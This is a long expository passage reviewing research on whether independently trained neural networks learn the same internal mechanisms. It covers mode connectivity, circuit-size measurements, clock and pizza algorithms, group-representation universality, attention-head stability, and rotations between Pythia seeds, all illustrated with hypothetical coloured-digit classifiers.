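Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, proposed a link between barriers and mechanisms. They assume that a few independent variables, such as shape and background, generate each image, and that each image corresponds to only one setting of those variables. A network is invariant to a variable if randomising it leaves the average loss unchanged:

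L(original images) = average of L(images with that variable randomised)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same variables.

Lubana and colleagues claim that if two low-loss networks have a barrier between them even after matching, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They say in the abstract that they demonstrate this, but in the body of the paper they state it as a conjecture. They prove it for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks.

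In these experiments, as with the coloured digits, an added cue indicated the label. In one, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 box to each small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, at a position that depended on its class. In another, they joined each photograph to a picture of clothing from a corresponding class. They trained some networks with these cues and some without. They found curved low-loss paths between networks that relied on the box and networks that ignored it, but no straight ones, even after matching the networks' neurons.

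They also took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them (continued training them) on images without boxes. At a low or medium learning rate, which scales each weight change, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept relying on the box. A high learning rate produced a barrier between the networks and their starting points, and their predictions no longer depended on the box.

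A cue learned in earlier training can still mislead a network after fine-tuning on images without that cue. Lubana and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 networks on images, 70% of which had boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. Their accuracy was 75.8% on test images without boxes but only 27.7% when boxes appeared at random positions. Networks trained from scratch on the same 2,500 images scored 47.5% on both tests.

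Lubana and colleagues tested the conjecture further with a fine-tuning method that has two terms. One creates a barrier between the old network and the new one, and the other pulls together the network's average activity on images with and without boxes. With both terms, accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes rose to 72.3%, which they regard as support for the conjecture. But in their ablation, accuracy was 72.1% without the barrier term, so the other term produced nearly all of the gain. The barrier term did help remove the benefit of correctly placed boxes, which still raised accuracy from 75.9% to 90% without it but gave no benefit under the full method.

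The definition of mechanistic similarity is too coarse for comparing equally robust digit classifiers. If shape and colour are the only variables, any two networks that follow shape and ignore colour count as mechanistically similar, however they process shape. Telling them apart would require finer variables, such as slant, stroke width and whether a loop is closed. The absence of a loss barrier on the straight path between two networks also wouldn't prove that they share a mechanism, because Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptional cases in which dissimilar networks are linearly connected.

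Later tests on language models also suggest that the mechanism depends on the training run. According to Biderman and colleagues, random variation can make training runs fall into clusters that generalise differently. They report that these clusters correspond to separate low-loss regions, citing Juneja and colleagues (2023), and to different internal mechanisms, citing Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models. This is good evidence that chance can determine which mechanism a network learns. But because these networks generalise differently, they aren't behaviourally equivalent on shifted tests, as the contingency hypothesis requires.

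### Thirty networks that compute parity

He and colleagues come closer to testing that case. They measure the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components that an experimenter can swap to make the output follow a donor input. If μ_S is the share of interchange interventions that succeed when the experimenter swaps a set S, the circuit size at threshold τ is

M_τ = min{ |S| : μ_S > τ }

where |S| is the number of components in S.

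Thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, were trained to read sequences of ones and zeros and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were right on all 64 possible six-bit sequences.

Each intervention used two three-bit beginnings, a base and a donor, and a three-bit ending. For example, if the base is 110, the donor 100 and the ending 010, the base and ending together contain three ones, so the network should normally output "odd". If the swapped units carry the parity, the network should respond as if its input had begun with the donor. The donor and ending together contain two ones, so the output should change to "even". He and colleagues tried every subset of the six units on all 512 combinations of base, donor and ending.

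At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed a circuit of two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four, although they all gave identical answers.

The 0.9 threshold is more lenient than it looks. In half of the combinations, the base and donor have the same parity, so the right answer doesn't change and even swapping no units would succeed. A set of units that causes no errors in that half can reach 0.9 by changing the answer in only 80% of the cases where it should change.

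### Two attention heads or three

He and colleagues made a similar comparison in language models. They used the same name-completion task as Schiffman, in which the right answer is "Mary" if the sentence repeats "John". The donor prompt repeats "Mary", so its right answer is "John". The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the experimenters swapped their outputs at the final word. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that a Stanford group had trained from different seeds. Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.8%.

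The scores in the table are the highest success rates for sets of up to two and up to three heads. The sizes at 0.98 follow from He and colleagues' scores.

| Model | Up to two heads | Up to three heads | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
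| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The difference between GPT-2 small and the other models may not come from the seed, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models scale their attention differently. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other avoids these differences. All five need two heads at a threshold of 0.90 and three at 0.98. They differ only at thresholds in between, because their best pairs of heads succeed at rates from 0.905 to 0.975. This looks more like variation in how well two heads work than a difference in mechanism. The pairs are also in similar positions, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

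Circuit size can also change within a single run. For seed 21, He and colleagues measured the best pair at five points over the second half of training. Its success rates were 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963, so the circuit size needed to reach 0.95 rose from two to three and then returned to two. Accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. In one recurrent network, the size fell from four to three along the straight line between the weights saved at two early checkpoints, with 100% accuracy on both sides of the change.

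These results strengthen the argument that behaviour doesn't determine circuit size. But they make it harder to attribute a difference in size to the seed, since sizes can differ within one run nearly as much as they do between some seeds.

Larger models with similar accuracy can also have circuits of different sizes. Three Qwen2.5 models recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three. These models differ in more than their seeds, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the seed.

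### How often ordinary estimates mislead

Some apparent differences in circuit size may be statistical errors. Researchers usually estimate each circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it passes a threshold. He et al. tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

Chance explains much of this. With 100 prompts and a success rate near 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, it is still about 0.7 points. Researchers also test many sets of heads, and the claim appears true if any one set scores well by chance.

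He and colleagues propose a stricter rule. For each set, they calculate a ratio that measures how much better the results fit a success rate above the threshold than one at or below it. They accept the claim only when the average ratio over all the sets reaches 20, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. The rule accepted no false claims in 3,600 tests of them on the language models.

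A circuit that barely passes the threshold takes a larger experiment to confirm. At a threshold of 0.9, confirming that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair scores 0.975, and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair scores 0.905. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the score and the threshold. A study of digit classifiers would face the same problem, and with too few pairs of images it could find different circuit sizes in identical networks.

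### Redundancy or a different algorithm

Even a real difference in circuit size may only mean that one network spreads the same computation over more components. Suppose each attention head contributes a share of the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". Swapping a head reverses its contribution, because the donor prompt calls for the other name. If D is the original gap and c_i is the share of head i, the gap after swapping a set S is

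D(1 − 2 Σ c_i), summed over the heads in S

The answer changes once the swapped heads' shares add up to more than half. Two networks that add up the same evidence in the same way can therefore require different numbers of swaps. If the largest shares are 30% and 25%, swapping two heads is enough, but if they are 22%, 20% and 18%, it takes three.

This account ignores how earlier heads influence later ones, but GPT-2 small's scores are consistent with it. They rise from 0.072 for the best single head to 0.466 for two heads and 0.905 for three, as they would if several heads made similar contributions.

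The same objection applies to the parity networks. Two networks could each represent parity along a single direction in their activity, with that direction lying mostly along two hidden units in one network and spread across four in the other. The number of units would differ even though the causal core had one dimension in both. He and colleagues count units and heads in these comparisons, so their results show that the circuits differ but don't establish that the networks use different algorithms.

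An experimenter could test for redundancy by swapping each component separately and recording how the output scores change on each input. Redundant components should have proportional effects across inputs. A component with a distinct function should affect the output on different inputs, or only in combination with other components. Two networks with the same circuit size may still use different algorithms, so matching sizes don't establish a shared mechanism.

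### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition provides an example of different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas studied small transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo p. Both of the main algorithms they found place the numbers on a circle, as Schiffman's networks did, with a whole number k that fixes the rotational mode:

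θ_a = 2πka / p

The clock algorithm adds the angles. It multiplies coordinates, using identities such as

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c). The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors instead. Their sum has length

2 |cos((θ_a − θ_b) / 2)|

and lies on a line through the centre at the angle (θ_a + θ_b) / 2. The line identifies the correct answer, because doubling its angle gives θ_a + θ_b whichever way along the line the vector points. But the scores now depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

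score(c) ∝ |cos((θ_a − θ_b) / 2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

When p = 53 and k = 1, the first factor is 0.998 for numbers that differ by 1. Numbers that differ by 26 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, and the factor falls to 0.03. The correct answer still has the highest score, but its lead over the others almost disappears. A network can compensate for these weak cases by using several rotational modes, since different modes are weak for different pairs.

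The two algorithms can give identical answers, so comparing labels would miss the difference. An experimenter can detect it by keeping the sum fixed and changing the distance between the numbers. The clock's scores stay the same, while the pizza's shrink as the numbers' points move towards opposite sides of the circle. Redundancy can't explain this difference, because the scores from extra copies of the clock still wouldn't depend on the distance.

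Zhong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, but weaker evidence that the seed affects which one they learn. They found that both initialisation and training settings could affect the algorithm, but it changed most clearly when they varied how strongly the network used attention. Some networks also ran several algorithms in parallel. Digit classifiers that share an architecture and training settings would have fewer sources of divergence.

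### What the digit classifiers should do if contingency is right

Activity from one digit classifier should often fail to work in another, even if both label every test image the same way. The failures should be most visible in the middle layers. The clock and pizza networks both start from points on a circle and both end with the highest score on the correct sum, so they differ mainly in between. Digit classifiers might likewise begin with similar edge detectors and end with similar digit scores, but combine the edges differently.

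An experimenter could also fork a digit classifier at steps 0, 100, 500 and 2,000, train all the copies to the same accuracy, and transfer activity within each pair. If the mechanism depends on the training run, transfer should work better after later forks and worst between networks with different initial weights. Most of the drop in transfer should come from the initial weights if Frankle and colleagues' MNIST result carries over. If training converges on a shared mechanism, the time of the fork should make no difference once the networks are equally robust.

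If the contingency hypothesis is right, early training should also have a lasting effect. Suppose one group of networks trains for its first few hundred steps on digits with filled-in loops, then on normal digits until it matches a second group trained only on normal digits. The first group should still rely less on loops, so interchange interventions on loop-related activity should change its answers less often than the second group's. Testing both groups on filled digits would be another check, provided that filled digits weren't among the tests that established behavioural equivalence.

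Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish variation that falls into a few discrete clusters from variation along a continuous spectrum. With enough seeds, the pattern of successful transfers would show which kind is present. If there were clusters, activity would transfer successfully between networks in the same cluster but not between clusters, which would suggest distinct algorithms. A spectrum would look more like the five Stanford models, whose best pairs of heads work to varying degrees.

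Experimenters can test for different mechanisms without an alignment map by comparing the networks' output scores. Networks with different mechanisms should be least certain about different images, even after allowing for images that are hard for all of them. For example, one network might lose confidence as a 7 becomes more slanted, and another as the strokes become thinner. If every network loses confidence on the same images and to the same degree, differences in the number of filters are more likely to be redundancy.

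## The case for a shared core with parts that vary

Some of the evidence for convergence is compatible with the evidence for contingency. Schiffman's modular-addition networks all used rotations, though not the same ones. The five Stanford models that He and colleagues tested all relied on a pair of attention heads in similar positions, but the pair worked better in some models than in others. Under the shared-core hypothesis, cases like these are typical, and only the components around a common core depend on the training run.

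### Four tests for a core

Any two networks have something in common, so the shared-core hypothesis is meaningful only if evidence could rule out a candidate core. A candidate, such as a set of 12 filters in the second layer of the digit classifier, has to pass four tests.

1. It is sufficient for classifying by shape, within a stated tolerance.
2. It is necessary, with accuracy at about chance without it.
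3. It recurs beyond chance. Two random sets of 12 filters out of 50 have 12 × 12 / 50, or 2.9, in common on average, so an overlap of three would mean nothing.
4. It is specific to the behaviour. Networks that classify by colour don't use it, and neither do untrained ones.

The last test matters because a filter that just passes the ink on to later layers could be necessary in every network, including the ones that classify by colour.

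The hypothesis has three versions. The networks might run the same algorithm in different components, in which case the core is a subspace of activity rather than a list of filters. They might share particular filters and differ in the rest. Or they might use different members of one family of algorithms, as Schiffman's networks did with their rotational modes.

The version in which different components run the same algorithm is close to the convergence hypothesis, which also allows a mechanism to be in different filters in different runs. But if only the core is shared, the components outside it still affect the output, perhaps on slanted or badly written digits, and their effects differ between runs.

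### A family of algorithms for combining permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group. Given two reorderings, a and b, the network has to name the one reordering, ab, that has their combined effect.

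Chughtai and colleagues worked out a three-step algorithm for this that uses a representation, ρ. A representation assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

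The score is highest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then cancels ab. Modular addition is the special case where the matrices are rotations, and choosing a representation means choosing a rotational mode.

The five-object group has six basic representations, apart from a trivial one. With the "standard" representation, the score is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that is wrong by a single swap scores 2. The "sign" representation gives 1 if abc⁻¹ is an even number of swaps and −1 if it is an odd number. It can't identify the answer alone, since half of the 120 candidates score 1. But if a network adds the two scores with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer still scores 2, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

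The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used these two representations. Removing the hidden-layer directions for ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly among 120 answers. Removing the directions for the sign representation raised it to only 0.0009. Keeping only the 17 output directions that belong to the two representations lowered the loss by 12%. These results are good evidence that the two representations are sufficient and necessary in this one network, though its performance depends mostly on the standard representation.

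Networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups with four seeds each, all fitted the three-step description, but their representations varied. Over 50 seeds on the group of permutations of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard. Some learned more than two or learned different ones, and none learned the six-dimensional representation.

The networks don't always favor the representation that works best. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another representation, which scores the right answer 4 and the best wrong answer 1. Its lead of 3 is larger than the standard representation's lead of 2, but the networks learned the standard one more often. Chughtai and colleagues call their result weak universality, meaning that networks follow common principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. They reject strong universality,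 the view that every network has the same features and circuits.

Whether this supports a shared core depends on the test. If two networks have no representation in common, cross-network transfer should fail, as it would between different rotational modes, and that failure could fairly count as evidence for contingency. But if the networks belong to one family, whatever the next seed produces should come from six known options, which contingency doesn't predict. The family prediction also requires every network to combine its matrices in the same way. Finding the expected representations at the input isn't enough to show that, because Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks both began with points on a circle but combined them differently.

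### Similar dynamics with different weights

In a much larger study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering recent inputs, generating a sine wave, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. Each setting had 50 networks with different initial weights, all trained to the same error threshold. Yamins and Nayebi cite this study in support of contravariance.

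Huang and colleagues measured variation at three levels. For behaviour, they took the spread of errors on trials that lasted longer than those in training. For weights, they took the distance between two networks' weight matrices after the best renumbering of units. For dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its present one, after expanding the recorded activity into more dimensions. The distance between networks X and Y is then

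d = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖, over all rotations and reflections C

so two networks count as similar if one's dynamics are a rotated version of the other's. The table gives the effect of increasing each of four factors on the variation between networks.

| Factor | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Less | Less | More |
| Feature learning | More | Less | More |
| Network size | Less | Less | Less |
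| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less | Less | Less |

Feature learning is the degree to which a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Its effect on behaviour is the least certain of the effects listed. In a 2026 summary of the work, Huang and Rajan state in one sentence that feature learning made behaviour more consistent, but their explanation and figure caption indicate that it made behaviour less consistent. They suspect that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training task.

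The first row is what one would expect if networks ran the same algorithm in different components. Huang and colleagues suggest that the weights vary more because a harder task moves them further from their initial values, so different networks end up further apart.

The second row is a reason for caution, because if dynamics can become more alike while behaviour on longer trials becomes less alike, the measure of dynamics misses something that affects behaviour. The measure also covers a network's activity as a whole, without testing which part causes the output. The networks matched only on training error, so they weren't behaviourally equivalent on shifted tests. The results therefore concern how much networks vary and don't identify a core.

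Cao and Yamins's reasoning suggests that small networks should be more alike than large ones, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they held the strength of feature learning constant. A pruned classifier is both smaller and sparser than the original, so this disagreement leaves open whether pruning would make digit classifiers more alike.

Other work on recurrent networks gives examples of both a family of solutions and a common part. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorts the solutions to each task into a handful of types. In a two-neuron network, it traces the type to the initial connections, so the type a seed will produce should be partly predictable. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), several internal structures solve the same task, but the group of units behind one slow rhythm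 remains relatively independent in most runs.

A core can recur across seeds even if the task doesn't require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that steers training away from the usual solutions by penalising a new network when a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks still solved the tasks, but without fixed points, the stable activity patterns in which ordinary networks store information. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult tests that differed from the training data. A core found in every ordinary seed may therefore reflect what training finds easily. It would still count as a shared core, but there would be no reason to expect it under a different training method.

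### Which attention heads recur

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for recurring components directly. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style language model, with 50 seeds for most variants and five for the largest, GPT-2 small. Each attention head has a table of weights that records how strongly each position in a text draws on the positions before it. To score a head, Bali and colleagues compared its tables with those of every head in the same layer of another network, over a fixed set of prompts, and kept the best match:

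stability of head i = average over other networks of max_j (mean similarity of heads i and j)

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The deeper models showed the same pattern, with stable heads in the early and late layers and the least stable ones around the middle.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer. Almost any of them would have had a good match in another network. The first position in a text can attend only to itself, so all heads have identical attention there. This may partly explain why stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The pattern that recurs in layer 1 could be a generic attention pattern with no specific role in any behaviour.

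If particular heads formed a shared core, the heads that matter most should also recur. Bali and colleagues tested this by ablating heads and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. The correlation between stability and damage was small and noisy, but it became more negative in later layers, where less stable heads tended to matter more. This counts against the version of the hypothesis in which networks share particular components.

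The evidence gives more support to the version in which networks use the same algorithm but carry it out in different components. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the main channel to which every head adds its output, was more similar across seeds than the heads were. They used a different similarity measure for it, though, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. They also found that AdamW, a training rule that applies weight decay separately from the error signal, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no effect on prediction quality. How much two seeds have in common can therefore depend on a setting that can't be inferred from the scores.

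Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) provide similar but less formal evidence in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They mapped how the heads of a small two-layer model contribute to predicting different kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces. The maps from four seeds had much the same layout, with some local differences. Wang and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and a similar layout doesn't show that the same parts are necessary.

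### Early and late layers in vision networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, studied image classifiers, so their results are easier to extend to the coloured digits. They trained pairs of ResNet and VGG networks from different seeds on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a map from one network's activity to the other's and measured how well it predicted the activity on held-out images. They used three kinds of map: one that could only pair up units, one that could rotate or reflect the activity, and the most flexible, which could be any linear map.

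Under all three mappings, the networks were most alike in the early layers and less alike with depth. Rotations aligned them nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps. Pairing up individual units aligned them less well, with correlations between 0.225 and 0.791 across the layers of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But when Kapoor and colleagues scrambled one network's activity with a random rotation, the pairing scores almost always fell, so single filters in these networks have partial counterparts across seeds. Vision transformers showed no such drop.

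They then tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images. The early layers stayed as similar as before, while the deeper layers diverged. Taken at face value, this is a shared core in the early layers, with deeper layers that vary.

But the early layers probably fail the test of specificity. Even before training, they compute something close to a linear function of the pixels, so a linear map can match them well. Training barely changed their similarity, and a network that relies on texture would have similar early layers too. Most of the alignment in other layers appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from shared images and architecture, and much less comes from the demands of the task. If they are right, a digit classifier that relies on shape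 might match one that relies on colour almost as well as it matches another shape classifier.

The divergence in deeper layers may also be weak evidence about robust networks. Across the 17 image sets, the deeper layers were most alike where the networks classified most accurately. Altered images often fooled these ordinary networks, and two networks that make different errors will differ internally. Digit classifiers that reach 98% on reshuffled colours might stay aligned through to the output. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test equally robust networks, and they measured correlations without intervening on the activity.

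### One core under different inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) intervened on five Pythia language models and tested sufficiency and necessity separately. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and performed a copying task. Each sequence contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target.

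Each sequence used words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, or from a mix of the bands in a control condition. For each model and condition, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits from fresh samples of text, for a total of 75. They replaced the activity on each connection with activity from a sequence in which the first five words don't recur, and discarded the connection if the output hardly changed. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and removing any circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less.

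The strict core of a model is the set of connections that appear under all five conditions. The table shows how much of the full circuit's accuracy this core recovered on its own, and the average overlap between circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

| Pythia model | Accuracy recovered by strict core | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions |
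|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 71.4% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 66.9% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 53.3% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 44.7% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 13.7% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Connections that appeared under only one condition recovered nothing on their own. The majority core consists of connections found under at least three of the five conditions. It closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest, which was too inaccurate at the task for a stable estimate. Only the strict core seems to fade as models grow. A similar majority core was sufficient in a second task, subject–verb agreement.

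Redundancy can explain the difference. Suppose one step of the copying can use either of two connections, and the extraction keeps one of them at random under each condition. The probability that it keeps the same one all five times is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, so the strict core will usually lack that step. But one of the two must be kept at least three times, so the majority core always includes a connection for that step. A larger model with more such alternatives would have a weaker strict core even if its mechanism were just as consistent. In the largest model, the strict core still contained all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads.

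The connections outside the strict core didn't specialise in particular words. In the largest model, adding one condition's extra connections to the core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points under that condition and by an average of 73.3 points under the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as found under a single condition, but the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added everything outside the core.

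They also swapped activity between conditions at the final position, and in the four larger models the output followed the donor at least 94% of the time. This test is less informative because the swap worked best in late layers, where a full replacement can simply transfer the answer.

How an experimenter isolates a core can affect whether it seems sufficient. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the core's components, instead of only the selected ones, the accuracy of the largest model's core rose by 85 percentage points. Keeping 12 filters in a digit classifier with all their outgoing weights is therefore the more lenient test of sufficiency.

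This core is common to different inputs within one trained model. The shared-core hypothesis requires a core common to different seeds, but Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't compare connections between models. In the largest model, circuits for the same condition overlapped by only 0.385 on average, although they worked equally well on each other's test sequences. A similarly low overlap between circuits from two seeds therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence of two mechanisms.

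### Can any result count as a shared core?

The obvious objection is that the hypothesis fits any result, because an experimenter can call whatever transfers between networks the core and the rest the part that varies. A majority rule worsens the problem, since the experimenter could keep lowering the number of networks required until something counted as core.

Part of the reply is that a shared core requires both a recurring part that is specific to shape and other parts whose effects on the output differ between runs. If the parts outside the core do nothing, or only duplicate it, the networks share their whole mechanism and the convergence hypothesis is right. If the only recurring parts are ones that colour classifiers also use, nothing specific to shape recurs and the evidence favours contingency.

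The tests can also return a negative answer, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with a control experiment. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven networks learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that six of these used different components for each rule.

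Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, more than the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. In a functional test, the extra connections for one rule brought no benefit under the other, which ruled out the shared core that the excess overlap alone could have suggested.

These replies work only if the experimenter sets the thresholds before seeing the results. They also work less well for the version that proposes a family of algorithms than for the others. Chughtai and colleagues could list the possible members because mathematicians had already classified the representations of each group. Nobody has a similar list of algorithms for recognising a 7. Without one, an experimenter could describe almost any set of shape classifiers as a family, so this version isn't yet testable on the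 digits. To test it fairly, someone would have to define the family after studying some networks and then predict the mechanisms of new ones.

### Predictions for the coloured digits

If particular filters form a core, the number shared by all the networks should level off as the experimenter adds seeds. For random sets of 12 filters out of 50, the expected number shared by n networks is 50 × (12/50)ⁿ, which is 2.9 for two networks, 0.7 for three and 0.04 for five. With a true core of eight filters, the number would level off at eight. If interchangeable filters hide part of the core, as in the Pythia models, the number should level off under a majority rule, set in advance, that counts filters shared by most of the networks.

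If networks share a core but vary elsewhere, transferring core activity from one network to another should change the second network's answer to the donor's digit. Transferring activity from outside the core should fail, with effects that differ from pair to pair even under the best alignment map. Under the convergence hypothesis, both kinds of transfer should work, and under the contingency hypothesis, both should often fail.

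Transferring core activity into a colour classifier should have little effect, even if that network contains some shape information. If the transfer works there too, the supposed core is probably a general way of encoding the image. The comparison is most useful in the 500-unit layer, because Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that the first layer will match across networks no matter what they rely on.

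A core may also form early, as most of the alignment did in Kapoor and colleagues' networks. Copies forked after the first epoch should then share a core but differ in their other components, so ablating those other components should cause mistakes on different images in each copy.

Finally, how much networks vary outside the core should depend on training conditions. If Huang and colleagues' results carry over from recurrent networks, wider classifiers and classifiers trained with a sparsity penalty should differ less from seed to seed. Researchers who tested only wide networks could then see what looks like convergence, even if the same experiment on narrow networks would show a core with parts that vary.

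## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

Cross-network transfer depends on an alignment map, and experimenters have to decide which transformations to allow in that map. They will find few matches between digit classifiers if the map can only renumber filters, but matches almost everywhere if it can transform activity in any way. Supporters of convergence and contingency can therefore disagree about whether the same two networks share a mechanism because they mean different things by "the same mechanism".

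### Five levels of sameness

Two digit classifiers can match at five levels, listed here from the strictest to the loosest.

1. *Same weights.* Every weight in one network equals the corresponding weight in the other.
2. *Same components after reordering.* Each filter in one network has a counterpart in the other with the same connections, though perhaps in a different position.
3. *Same subspace after rotation.* A rotation turns the relevant activity of one network into that of the other, even if no single filter has a counterpart.
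4. *Same causal variables.* Both networks compute the same intermediate quantity, such as whether a digit contains a closed loop, and changing it has the same effect on the answer.
5. *Same algorithm.* Both networks also combine their variables in the same way.

The clock and pizza networks show how a pair can match in its variables and differ in its algorithm, since both represented numbers as angles but combined the angles differently. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make the comparison of algorithms testable. A network implements an algorithm if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that matching interventions on both lead to matching outputs. (The shared invariances of Lubana and colleagues are a looser standard than any of the five.)

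### Reordering the hidden units

A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units shows why identical weights are too much to ask for. Let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), output = 3h₁ + h₂

For the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units have activity 3 and 1, and the output is 10. Now swap the two units, along with their connections:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + 3h₂

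All six weights have changed, and the hidden activity is now 1 and 3, but the output is still 10. The output for any other input would also be unchanged.

A layer of n units has n! orderings, so the 50 second-layer filters of the digit classifier have about 3 × 10⁶⁴, all with the same function. Two seeds have practically no chance of arriving at the same ordering, so different weights don't show whether the mechanisms differ. ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the function, so a fair comparison of components has to allow for scale as well as order.

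### Rotating the activity

Rotation is a broader kind of change than reordering because it can mix units together. The activity of two units is a point in a plane, and rotating the plane gives new coordinates that each mix the two units but preserves distances. In a transformer's residual stream, no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates, so rotating the stream and adjusting the neighbouring weights leaves the function unchanged, although the network's normalisation step complicates this slightly. Nothing in training favours one rotation over another.

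McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations between nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy to reconstruct each activity pattern as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. On the other copies, the autoencoder's average score was below zero from the third layer onwards, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after a single rotation fitted on one batch of activity.

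McCann's fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, was 31.99, and a random rotation of a 512-dimensional space has a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann concludes that the seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

The recovered scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to check brackets, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity. A rotation could therefore restore most of the score by matching the overall spread of the activity, without matching any features. A better test is whether the same features respond to the same text. In Pythia, their average correlation across seeds was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore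 reveals shared features, but they match only partially.

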